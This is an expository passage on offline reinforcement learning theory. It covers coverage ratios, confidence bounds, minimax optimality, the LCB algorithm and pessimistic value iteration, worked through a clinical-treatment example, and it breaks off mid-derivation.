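# Minimax optimality of confidence-bound pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

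## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with making decisions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of its algorithms learn by trying a decision, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, the learner receives a dataset of past decisions and outcomes, cannot gather more, and must produce a rule for future decisions from that data alone. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate this setting with clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where people are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on real patients early in its training can hurt them, a risk avoided by training on logs of ordinary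 operation.

A decision that appears only a few times in a fixed dataset can look excellent by luck. Pessimistic methods therefore subtract a penalty from each estimate, which is larger when there are fewer records. Since about 2020, theorists have proved that several of these methods come close to the best performance any method could guarantee.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. In a clinic that treats a chronic illness, for example, the *state* s is the patient's condition at a visit, the *action* a is the treatment, and the *reward* r is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the patient does afterward. The next state s′ is random, and its probabilities P(s′ | s, a) depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

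The *value* of a policy is the total reward it brings on average. Two conventions keep that total finite. Either the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* H, or it runs forever and a *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \text{actions from } \pi\right]$$

If rewards are between 0 and 1, the discounted value is at most 1/(1−γ). This bound is called the effective horizon, and it equals 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The policy's overall score, J(π), is the average of V over patients' states when they first arrive. At least one policy, π*, has the highest possible value from every state.

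Much of the later analysis uses two special cases. A *multi-armed bandit* has one state and one decision, as if the clinic had to pick a single treatment for everybody. A *contextual bandit* has many states but still only one step. Patients arrive in different conditions, each receives one treatment, and the choice does not affect who arrives next.

### The dataset and its shortfalls

The dataset holds N records of the form (s, a, r, s′). The *behavior policy* is the process that chose the recorded actions, here the prescribing habits of the clinic's doctors. The probability that a record shows action a taken in state s is μ(s, a), and the number of such records is N(s, a).

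Theorists usually assume that the records are independent draws, although successive visits by one patient are not independent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption to simplify the exposition and notes that the results often extend to one continuous trajectory. It also assumes that the learner knows the reward function exactly, so only the transitions need estimating. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) instead treats rewards as random and estimates their averages from the records.

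A learned policy π̂ is judged by its *suboptimality*, or regret, J(π*) − J(π̂). In the one-step clinic, a suboptimality of 0.05 means that patients do 0.05 worse on average than under the best policy. Some theorems bound the average suboptimality over all the datasets the clinic might have collected. Others give a high-probability bound. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the form of these bounds, which is that the learned policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1−δ. For a one-step problem, a high-probability bound also gives a bound on the average, because the bound fails with probability at most δ and suboptimality is at most 1, so failures add at most δ to the average.

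### Measuring coverage

How small the suboptimality can be depends on what the records contain. To measure this, define the *occupancy* d^π(s, a) as the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted as before. Then compare it with the data:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here 0/0 counts as 0, and a positive number over 0 counts as infinite. *Uniform coverage* requires C^π to be reasonably small for every policy π, and C denotes the largest of these ratios. *Single-policy coverage* requires only C*, the ratio for the best policy, to be reasonably small. The literature also calls these ratios concentrability coefficients.

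Suppose 60% of the clinic's patients have a mild form of the illness and 40% have a severe form. Each patient receives one of two drugs, and the best policy gives drug A to mild cases and drug B to severe ones.

| State and action | Share of records, μ | Share under the best policy, d* | d*/μ | Largest share under any policy | Largest share/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, drug A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
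| Mild, drug B | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Severe, drug A | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Severe, drug B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 1.03 |

The largest entry in the fourth column is C* = 2, and the largest in the last column is C = 40. The gap comes entirely from severe patients on drug A, a combination the doctors almost never tried. If they had never tried it, C would be infinite, but C* could still be 2. A C* of 2 means that whatever the best policy does appears in the records at least half as often as it would under that policy.

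C* is at least 1 because μ and d* both sum to 1 over all pairs, so d* cannot be smaller than μ everywhere. C* equals 1 only when μ and d* are identical, in which case the records are *expert data* and copying the doctors would be a sensible strategy. In a bandit, the formula simplifies to C* = 1/μ(a*), where a* is the best action. For example, if a quarter of the records show the best treatment, C* is 4.

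The clinic cannot compute C* from its records, because it doesn't know which policy is best. If drug A were better for severe cases, C* would be 40 for the same records. C* describes how hard a problem is and appears in the guarantees, but the learner doesn't need to know it.

The gap between the two requirements can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Jiang and Xie give an example from Chen and Jiang's *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a tree-shaped process in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state. With |A| actions and H steps, there are |A|^H possible last moves. Their probabilities in the data sum to at most 1, so at least one has probability no greater than 1/|A|^H, but a policy that always takes the actions leading to that move reaches it with probability 1. The uniform ratio is therefore at least |A|^H for any dataset,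 which is over a million for two actions and twenty steps. If half of the recorded sequences follow the best path, however, C* is at most 2 for any horizon.

The tree is an extreme case because different histories never lead to the same state. Suppose instead that the patient's state never changes and the doctors choose between two drugs by tossing a coin. Any particular sequence of twenty prescriptions still has only about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, which ruins methods that reweight whole histories. But C is only 2, since every visit is to the same state and each drug accounts for half the records. This is why the coverage ratios compare visits to states and actions rather than entire histories.

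### Confidence intervals and the failure probability δ

Coverage determines how many records bear on each estimate, and a confidence interval turns that number into a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the simplest one. If n independent outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−δ their average differs from the true mean by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

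Suppose the clinic has 1,000 records, split as in the table, and sets δ = 0.05. The 300 records of mild patients on drug A determine that combination's average reward to within 0.08. The 10 records of severe patients on drug A leave a margin of 0.43, which rules out little of the 0-to-1 reward scale. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

That calculation is for one interval. A learner comparing every option needs all the intervals to hold at once, and among a hundred separate 95% intervals, about five should miss the true value. The standard solution is the *union bound*, which says that the chance of at least one of several events occurring is no more than the sum of their chances. If each of K intervals has failure probability δ/K, the chance that at least one misses is therefore at most δ. This changes log(2/δ) to log(2K/δ). For the four combinations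 in the table, the margins grow from 0.08 to 0.09 and from 0.43 to 0.50. Even a million simultaneous intervals would raise the first only to 0.17. Because this growth is so slow, theorists often leave logarithms out when they state results.

For problems with several steps, the uncertain quantity is the average value of the next state. Chen and colleagues also state Hoeffding's inequality for this case. The margin has the same form but is multiplied by the largest value any state can have, which may be as much as 1/(1−γ).

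If the clinic could draw its dataset many times, all the intervals would hold together in at least a fraction 1−δ of the draws. This does not make δ the probability that a conclusion from the one dataset in hand is wrong. δ also covers only the error that comes from having finitely many records. If the doctors score outcomes with a systematic bias, more records will narrow the intervals around the wrong number.

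### Minimax optimality

To judge whether an algorithm's margin of error is as small as it could be, theorists compare two bounds, which *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) explains in terms of the number of samples. An upper bound is a number of samples with which a particular algorithm can solve every problem in some class. A lower bound is a number below which every algorithm fails on at least one problem in the class. When the two match, the algorithm is *minimax optimal*. In practice, "match" nearly always means up to constant and logarithmic factors.

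The class is part of the claim. For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues take all combinations of a data distribution μ and reward distributions R for which 1/μ(a*) is at most C*. They then study

$$\inf_{\hat a}\ \sup_{(\mu,R)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(a^*) - r(\hat a)\right]$$

where r(a) is the mean reward of action a and â is the action an algorithm picks from the data. Read it from the inside out: take the algorithm's average suboptimality, find the problem in the class where that is worst, then look for the algorithm whose worst case is mildest. For C* of 2 or more, they proved that no algorithm can push this below a constant times √(C*/N), as long as N is large enough for that quantity to be less than 1. They also proved that choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound, meaning its estimate minus a penalty for scarce data, achieves the same rate up to a logarithm. Twice the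 C* therefore calls for twice the data, and half the suboptimality for four times the data.

Whether an algorithm is minimax optimal can depend on the class of problems. If C* is below 2, so that the best action makes up more than half of the records, the best achievable suboptimality falls exponentially in N. Minimax optimality also concerns only the hardest problems in the class, so an algorithm that is not minimax optimal may do better on easier ones.

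### From uniform to single-policy coverage

Before 2020, most guarantees for offline reinforcement learning assumed uniform coverage. In Chen and Jiang's version, which is typical, a constant C bounds the ratio of any distribution a policy could produce to the data distribution, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C. They trace this assumption to work by Munos in 2003. They also showed that it implicitly restricts the environment. As the tree illustrates, when the state space is very large and its dynamics are unrestricted, no data distribution makes a reasonable number of samples sufficient.

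In 2021, Rashidinejad and colleagues described the field as split between expert data, for which imitation works well, and data with uniform coverage, for which the ordinary offline algorithms had guarantees. Most real datasets lie somewhere between, and their owners often can't tell where. The ratio C* describes the whole range with one number. The idea was not new, but by their account only some online algorithms had guarantees that needed no stronger assumption. Around 2020, researchers had begun to build offline algorithms that avoid poorly covered states and actions, with good experimental results. Theoretical work on pessimism then showed that it could be enough for the data to cover one good policy.

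Later work has kept this change. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) says that coverage assumptions have steadily weakened since then, and it treats the minimax sample complexity of model-based methods as settled. These methods first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them. Chen and colleagues base their whole treatment of the offline problem on C*.

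Single-policy coverage can still fail. If drug A were best for severe patients but no doctor had ever prescribed it to them, C* would be infinite, and no analysis of those records could show that drug A was better. Pessimistic methods would still be useful because their guarantees hold against any policy the data cover, not only the best one. The clinic could expect to learn a policy nearly as good as giving drug A to mild cases and drug B to severe ones.

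## Lower confidence bounds for a single decision

The obvious method of choosing the action with the highest average reward in a fixed dataset can go wrong even in a bandit. Researchers call a bandit's actions *arms* and each record of an arm a *pull*.

### Why the highest average fails

Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit whose best arm always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the other arms gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is 1/4. Suppose nearly all the data come from the best arm. An inferior arm pulled only once still has a one-in-four chance of showing an average of 1, and choosing the arm with the highest average then reduces the expected reward by 1/4. With ten such arms, each pulled once, the chance that at least one has an average of 1 is 94%. More pulls of the best arm don't help, because its average is already exact.

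Their Proposition 1 establishes that for any N of at least 500 and any ε below 0.3, there is a bandit in which the best arm accounts for about 91% of the data distribution and the highest-average rule still has an expected suboptimality of at least ε. The proof uses a bandit with N³ arms, or 125 million when N = 500. The best arm always gives a reward of v, and each of the others gives 1.05v or nothing with equal probability. About 45 of the 500 records belong to inferior arms, almost certainly a different arm each time. Any of these arms that gave 1.05v in its one record has a higher average than the best arm. At least one almost certainly did, so the rule nearly always picks an inferior arm and loses almost half of v in expectation.

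The bandit in this proof changes with N. In any fixed bandit where every arm has some chance of appearing in the data, all the counts eventually grow and the arm with the highest average is the best arm. The proposition rules out a guarantee that shrinks with N and holds for every bandit in which the data cover the best arm well. The huge number of arms makes failure nearly certain, but two arms are enough for a constant loss. Suppose the bandit has only the arm that always gives reward 1/2 and one inferior arm, which makes up a share 1/N of the data distribution. The inferior arm then has about one pull on average, however large N is. It has the higher average about 11% of the time, which gives an expected loss of about 0.03.

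### The algorithm

The LCB algorithm subtracts a penalty from each average before comparing them. If r̂(a) is the average reward of arm a and N(a) the number of its pulls, the algorithm chooses

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\ \left[\hat r(a) - b(a)\right], \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of arms. An arm with no pulls gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The penalty is the Hoeffding margin from the previous section, with a union bound over the arms. With probability at least 1−δ, therefore, every arm's true mean lies within b(a) of its average.

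Suppose there are two arms and δ = 0.05.

| Arm | Pulls | Average | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.551 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.740 | 0.010 |

B has the highest average, but A has the highest lower confidence bound. This is not evidence that B is worse, because B's four pulls are compatible with almost any true mean. If B's average stayed at 0.75, the algorithm would switch to B after 56 pulls.

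The algorithm also picks the best of the 125 million arms. With N = 500 and δ = 1/500, an arm with one pull has a penalty of about 3.6, which exceeds the whole reward range, while the best arm's penalty is about 0.17. Every inferior arm therefore has a score of −1 or lower, and the best arm's score is at least −0.17.

### Why only the best arm's penalty counts

The loss of the LCB algorithm is at most twice the penalty of the best arm, whenever all the confidence intervals hold. The proof takes four lines:

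$$\begin{aligned}
r(a^*) &\le \hat r(a^*) + b(a^*) \\
&= \left[\hat r(a^*) - b(a^*)\right] + 2b(a^*) \\
&\le \left[\hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a)\right] + 2b(a^*) \\
&\le r(\hat a) + 2b(a^*)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the confidence interval for the best arm. The second rewrites it so that the best arm's score appears in brackets. The third line holds because the algorithm chose the arm with the highest score, and the last holds because the chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower confidence bound. Subtracting r(â) from both ends gives r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a*).

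The chosen arm's own penalty has disappeared. For comparison, the same steps for the highest-average rule give

$$r(a^*) \le \hat r(a^*) + b(a^*) \le \hat r(\hat a) + b(a^*) \le r(\hat a) + b(\hat a) + b(a^*)$$

and now b(â) remains. It can be the largest penalty of all, since a badly estimated arm is the likeliest to have a misleadingly high average. In the two-arm example, if A is the better arm, the bound is 0.79 for the highest-average rule and 0.10 for the LCB algorithm. If B is the better arm, the LCB bound is 1.48, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. Pessimism moves the whole burden onto how well the data cover the best arm.

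Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace this to an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Underestimating options does little harm as long as one good option escapes it, whereas a single large overestimate can ruin the choice. They give a bound for policies in general, which also covers partial pessimism. If u(π) is the uncertainty about the value of policy π, and the algorithm subtracts a fraction α of the full penalty, then with high probability

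$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min_\pi \left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\right] + (1-\alpha)\max_\pi u(\pi)$$

With no pessimism (α = 0), the bound includes the uncertainty of the worst-estimated policy. With full pessimism (α = 1), that term vanishes, but the uncertainty of the good policy counts twice. Buckman and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that this trade-off is usually worthwhile in practice. Most realistic problems, they reason, have many bad policies, few good ones, and too little data to estimate most of either, so an overestimated policy is probably a bad one.

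Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call the two-penalty inequality folklore, since they could not find an earlier paper that contains it. They also point out that the argument uses no structure of the bandit. It works for any set of options with valid confidence intervals, which is why the same four lines keep reappearing in the theory of pessimism. When they compared the rules for bandits, the bound for the highest average contained the penalty of one good arm and the largest penalty among all the arms worse than it. For the LCB algorithm, only the good arm's penalty remained. (If the number of pulls of each arm is fixed in advance, optimistic rules can be minimax optimal too, a finding that a later section takes up.)

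The proof also works with any arm a in place of the best arm a*, which gives r(a) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a). If the best treatment has five records and another that is only 0.02 worse has 900, the algorithm loses at most 0.02 plus twice the second treatment's small penalty, compared with the best treatment.

### From the penalty to a rate

To turn 2b(a*) into a guarantee in terms of N and C*, it remains to count the best arm's pulls. On average there are Nμ(a*) of them, which is at least N/C*. A standard inequality for counts, the Chernoff bound, shows that the actual number is at least half the average, except with probability at most exp(−Nμ(a*)/8). Putting half the average into the penalty gives

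$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1−2δ, provided that N is at least 8C* log(1/δ). One δ pays for the confidence intervals and the other for an unluckily small number of pulls.

To bound the average suboptimality, Rashidinejad and colleagues add 2δ, since a failure adds at most 1, and set δ = 1/N. For a fixed number of arms, the resulting bound is of order √(C* log N / N). With two arms, C* = 4 and N = 10,000, the bound is 0.13.

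### Two problems that look the same

The matching lower bound for C* ≥ 2 uses two bandits, each with two arms. In both, each data point comes from arm 2 with probability 1/C* and from arm 1 otherwise. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 − Δ in one bandit and 1/2 + Δ in the other, for a small gap Δ.

Any choice is wrong in one of the two bandits and loses Δ there. Only the roughly N/C* pulls of arm 2 help to tell the bandits apart. Detecting that a coin is off balance by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses. If Δ is about √(C*/N), the data therefore look much the same in both bandits, and every algorithm has a substantial chance of choosing wrongly in at least one. Its average loss in that bandit is at least a constant times √(C*/N).

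Take C* = 4 and N = 10,000 again, with Δ = 0.005. The data contain about 2,500 pulls of arm 2, so the arm's average reward has a standard error of 0.01. The two possible means, 0.495 and 0.505, are only one standard error apart. Even the best test is wrong about 31% of the time, so no algorithm can keep its average loss below about 0.0015 in both bandits.

That is a long way from 0.13. The two bounds match only in their rates, so 0.13 is a guarantee rather than a forecast.

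The argument needs C* to be at least 2 because both bandits must belong to the class. When arm 1 is best, its coverage ratio is 1/(1 − 1/C*), which is at most C* only if C* ≥ 2. When C* is below 2, the best arm can be identified as the one that appears most often in the records. The section on penalty width returns to that case.

### Several kinds of patient

In a contextual bandit with S states, the natural extension is to run the LCB algorithm separately in every state. If ρ(s) is the share of future patients in state s, coverage becomes

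$$C^* = \max_s \frac{\rho(s)}{\mu(s, \pi^*(s))}$$

and Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the average suboptimality is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

up to logarithms. They also proved a lower bound of the same form for every C* ≥ 1 and at least two states. One algorithm is therefore near-optimal from expert data to very poor data. The table shows the size of this expression for ten states, leaving out constants and logarithms.

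| C* | N = 10,000 | N = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.00025 |
| 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.0053 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.032 |

Four times as many records cut the error to a quarter with expert data, but only halve it at C* = 2. The fast rate disappears quickly as C* rises above 1. For ten states and 10,000 records, the square-root term is already as large as S/N at C* = 1.001.

The term S/N comes from states in which the best action never appears in the data. Suppose an expert treats a condition that affects one patient in N. There is a 37% chance that the N records include no such patient, which leaves no data on how to treat the condition. Choosing the wrong treatment would affect 1/N of future patients, so each rare condition adds at most about 1/N to the average loss, and S such conditions add at most about S/N. Imitating an expert has the same limitation.

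The C*−1 under the square root is harder to obtain. Applying the bandit proof in every state gives only √(SC*/N), which doesn't improve as the data approach expert quality. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore set aside states too rare to matter and split the rest into two groups, which they treat differently.

In some states, the best action is at least ten times as common in the data as all the other actions combined. Its penalty is then so much smaller than theirs that the algorithm almost certainly chooses it, whatever the observed rewards were. These states contribute almost nothing to the loss.

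In the rest, the two-penalty bound applies, but few patients can be in such states when C* is close to 1. Coverage forces the best actions to make up at least 1/C* of the data, which leaves at most 1 − 1/C* for all other actions. If 𝒮′ denotes this group of states and μ̄(s) the total share of the other actions in state s, then

$$\sum_{s\in\mathcal S'}\rho(s) \le C^*\sum_{s\in\mathcal S'}\mu(s,\pi^*(s)) \le 10C^*\sum_{s\in\mathcal S'}\bar\mu(s) \le 10(C^*-1)$$

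At C* = 1.01, for instance, at most a tenth of patients are in states where the best action doesn't dominate. The two-penalty losses over these states sum to order √(C*S/N) times the square root of the share of patients in them, and C*−1 comes from that square root.

The lower bound for C* between 1 and 2 uses the same idea in reverse. It puts a share 2−C* of the patients in a state with only one action and spreads the remaining C*−1 over S states. Each of those states has two equally common actions that are barely distinguishable in the data.

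Copying the most common action in each state can fail badly, even when the data are nearly expert. For C* = 1.5, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a problem with two states, one of which holds just under half of the patients. In that state, slightly more records show the wrong action than the right one, and in the other state every action earns the same. Copying the majority loses almost 0.5 however many records there are, while the loss of the LCB algorithm goes to zero as records accumulate. Buckman and colleagues make a similar comparison using a small set of expert demonstrations mixed with a large amount of random behavior. With enough random records, imitation fails, but a penalty based on uncertainty lets the learner keep using the expert's part of the data.

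As in the bandit, the constants are too large to guide practice. The contextual penalty, chosen to make the proof work, is √(2000 log(2S|𝒜|/δ)/N(s,a)), about 63 times as wide as the Hoeffding margin. With ten states, two actions, 10,000 records and the theorem's δ = 1/N, every penalty exceeds the full range of rewards.

### When every patient is different

Counting records per state stops working when the state includes age, blood pressure and a dozen test results, because hardly any two patients match. S is then effectively infinite, and the rate above is meaningless. The clinic may also want a rule that doctors can follow, such as a short decision tree. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) handles both problems by fixing a class Π of allowed policies and comparing lower confidence bounds for whole policies instead of single actions.

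Jin and colleagues assume that the learner knows the probability e(x, a) with which the behavior policy gave action a to a patient with characteristics x, as in a randomized trial. To estimate the value of a policy π, the learner takes the records in which the action agrees with π and divides each reward by the probability of that action. If the trial gave a drug to one patient in ten, each record of a patient who received it counts ten times. The estimate is then correct on average without any model of how rewards depend on x. Jin and colleagues refine this estimate by starting from predicted rewards and reweighting only the prediction errors.

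An estimate that depends on a few heavily weighted records is unreliable, and the penalty reflects this. Its main part is

$$R(\pi) \approx \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{1}{e(x_i, \pi(x_i))}}$$

The multiplier β makes the confidence bounds hold for all the policies in Π at once. It grows with the square root of the Natarajan dimension d of Π, which measures how flexible the class is. The dimension d is the largest number of patients who can each be assigned two different actions so that, whichever of the two we pick for each patient, some policy in Π makes all the same picks. A class of shallow decision trees has a smaller d than a class of deep ones.

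The four-line proof carries over with policies in place of arms, and the loss is at most 2R(π*). If the behavior policy takes the best policy's action with probability at least p for every patient, the loss is at most of order √(d/(pN)), up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss below 0.12√(d/(pN)), unless d is so large relative to pN that learning is hopeless. If future patients resemble those in the data, 1/p corresponds to C*. Because π* is the best policy in Π, the theorem does not bound how much a more flexible rule could gain.

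The usual approach in this literature is to choose the policy with the highest estimated value. Its guarantees have the same form, but with p replaced by the smallest probability of any action for any patient. They therefore require this probability to be above zero, a condition statisticians call overlap. If the best policy's actions always have probability at least 0.25 but some bad treatment has probability 0.001, the usual bound requires 250 times as much data as the pessimistic one. If the bad treatment has probability zero for some patients, the usual bound fails, but the pessimistic one doesn't change.

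This matters most for data from adaptive experiments. Many adaptive trials and recommendation systems reduce the probabilities of options that seem poor toward zero. Jin and colleagues allow this and require only a lower limit on the probabilities of the best policy's actions. If that limit declines as t^(−γ) at the t-th patient, for some γ between 0 and 1, the loss is of order √(d/N^(1−γ)), and a lower bound again matches it up to logarithms. For γ = 1/2, halving the loss takes sixteen times the data, compared with four times when the limit is constant.

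In their simulations with five arms, pessimism did better than choosing the arm with the highest average when the data were split unevenly among the arms, and about equally well when they were split evenly. In one setting, the best arm supplied 10% of the data and the second-best, which was nearly as good, supplied 80%. Both methods often missed the best arm, but the pessimistic one found the second-best. In a contextual simulation where the data alternately favored good and bad arms, pessimism with a small penalty β beat the highest-estimate rule, but with a large β it could do worse.

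They also turned 33 public classification datasets into bandit problems, with the class labels as arms and an adaptive algorithm collecting the data. Pessimism improved on the highest-estimate rule in many of them, mostly where the rarer actions had become very rare. They chose β by cross-validation from values between 0.1 and 15. The theorem requires much larger values, such as about 150 for two actions, d = 10, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. With that β and p = 0.25, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is about 6, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

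For the clinic, the harder requirement is knowing e(x, a). A randomized trial or a recommendation system can record these probabilities, but an analyst would have to estimate a doctor's prescribing probabilities from the same data as everything else. The standard methods for estimating them depend on overlap, the condition that Jin and colleagues set out to remove. Their paper leaves open the case where the probabilities are unknown.

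## Pessimistic value iteration for sequences of decisions

In a contextual bandit, each patient receives one treatment and never returns. If patients return, the first treatment also affects their state at the second decision, and errors in estimating the value of the second decision cause errors in estimating the value of the first.

### Working backwards from the last visit

Suppose every patient makes H visits, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let Q*_h(s, a) be the total reward a patient in state s can expect from visit h onward if the clinic gives treatment a now and makes the best choices afterward. The value V*_h(s) is the largest of these numbers over all treatments. *Value iteration* computes both, starting from the last visit and setting V*_{H+1} to zero:

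$$Q^*_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_h + V^*_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\right], \qquad V^*_h(s) = \max_a Q^*_h(s,a)$$

No visits follow the last one, so the best treatment for each state there is the one with the highest average reward, and that average is the state's value. One visit earlier, the clinic adds each treatment's average immediate reward to the average value of the states it may lead to, and picks the treatment with the highest total. After H rounds, it has the best treatment for every state at every visit.

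This calculation uses the true averages. For any function V of the next state s′, the Bellman backup 𝔹_hV is the expected value of r_h + V(s′) given state s and treatment a. A clinic with only a dataset has to use an estimate, 𝔹̂_hV, such as the average of r + V(s′) over the records that show treatment a in state s at visit h.

When values are estimated, taking the maximum tends to select overestimates, as in a bandit. The next backup then uses the overestimate as the value of the state, so treatments that lead to that state also look too good. The error can propagate back to the first visit.

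### Subtracting a penalty at every step

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proposed subtracting a penalty in every round. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration or PEVI, starts with V̂_{H+1} = 0 and repeats five operations for h = H, H−1, …, 1:

1. Estimate the backup 𝔹̂_hV̂_{h+1} for each state and action.
2. Subtract a penalty b_h(s, a) that reflects how uncertain the estimate is.
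3. Truncate the result to between 0 and H−h+1, the range of rewards still possible. The truncated number is the score Q̂_h(s, a).
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest score. This is the learned policy π̂_h.
5. Use that highest score as V̂_h(s) and step back one visit.

Algorithms that can gather new data often add the same quantity as a bonus to favor actions they have rarely tried, whereas PEVI subtracts it. Jiang and Xie describe the difference as leaving the current data distribution versus staying within it.

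Suppose a clinic sees each patient twice. At the first visit, it sends the patient down a left or right branch, with no immediate reward for either choice. Each branch leads to its own state, where only one treatment is available. In the records, 400 patients went left and averaged a reward of 0.60 at the second visit, while 5 went right and averaged 0.80. The penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

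| Branch | Records | Estimate, visit 2 | Penalty, visit 2 | Score, visit 2 | Penalty, visit 1 | Score, visit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Right | 5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |

Ordinary value iteration chooses the right branch, which scores 0.80 against 0.60 for the left, while PEVI chooses the left branch. Under PEVI, the right branch's score at the first visit would be −0.09, which truncation raises to 0.

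The clinic subtracts the penalty twice because it is uncertain both about how patients do at the second visit and about whether the first treatment leads there. If the right branch's estimate stayed at 0.80, it would need 45 records to be chosen, compared with 17 if the penalty were subtracted only once.

### Three sources of suboptimality

To find out what the penalty accomplishes, Jin, Yang and Wang split the suboptimality of a learned policy into three parts. Define the error

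$$\iota_h(s,a) = (\mathbb{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

which is positive where the score is too low and negative where it is too high. Then for any starting state,

$$\begin{aligned}
V_1^* - V_1^{\hat\pi} ={}& \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_h \iota_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h \iota_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} \\
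&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_h \big(\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*_h(s_h)) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi_h(s_h))\big)\Big]}_{\text{optimization error}}
\end{aligned}$$

The subscript on each expectation denotes the policy that patients follow in the real environment. The identity also holds for ordinary value iteration, which is PEVI with a penalty of zero.

The spurious correlation equals V̂_1 − V_1^π̂, the amount by which the method overrates its own policy. To see why, let a be the action that π̂ takes in state s at visit h. Then

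$$\hat V_h(s) - V_h^{\hat\pi}(s) = -\iota_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\hat V_{h+1}(s') - V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

and applying the same equation to the next visit, and the one after, adds up the errors along the path of π̂. The other two parts come from V*_1 − V̂_1 in the same way, with the path of the best policy instead.

The name refers to the learned policy and the errors coming from the same data. If they were independent, unbiased errors would cancel on average. But the policy favors overestimated actions, just as the highest-average rule favors overestimated arms. Jin, Yang and Wang illustrate this with a bandit whose arms all have mean reward 0 and normal noise with standard deviation 1. With ten arms pulled once each, the expected value of the highest average is 1.54, so the method overestimates its chosen arm by 1.54 on average. The intrinsic uncertainty averages zero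 in this bandit because the best policy does not depend on the data. The optimization error is never positive if the policy always takes the action with the highest score.

In the two-visit example, suppose the left branch truly brings 0.58 and the right branch 0.40.

| Part | Ordinary value iteration | PEVI |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | −0.02 | 0.08 |
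| Optimization error | −0.20 | 0 |
| Suboptimality | 0.18 | 0 |

Ordinary value iteration overrates the right branch by 0.40 and loses 0.18 by choosing it. PEVI underrates the left branch by 0.08 but loses nothing, because it still ranks that branch higher.

### Twice the penalties along the best path

The penalty makes the spurious correlation zero or negative, provided that it is wide enough everywhere. Jin, Yang and Wang call the penalties an *uncertainty quantifier* with failure probability δ if, with probability at least 1−δ,

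$$\left|(\hat{\mathbb{B}}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathbb{B}_h\hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\right| \le b_h(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } h$$

When this holds, the errors satisfy 0 ≤ ι_h(s, a) ≤ 2b_h(s, a) everywhere. Without truncation, ι_h is the estimation error, which lies between −b_h and b_h, plus the penalty b_h. Truncation preserves these bounds. Raising a negative score to 0 cannot make it too high, because rewards are never negative, and the upper limit never lowers a score as long as the intervals hold.

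The spurious correlation is then at most zero, the optimization error is at most zero, and only the intrinsic uncertainty is left:

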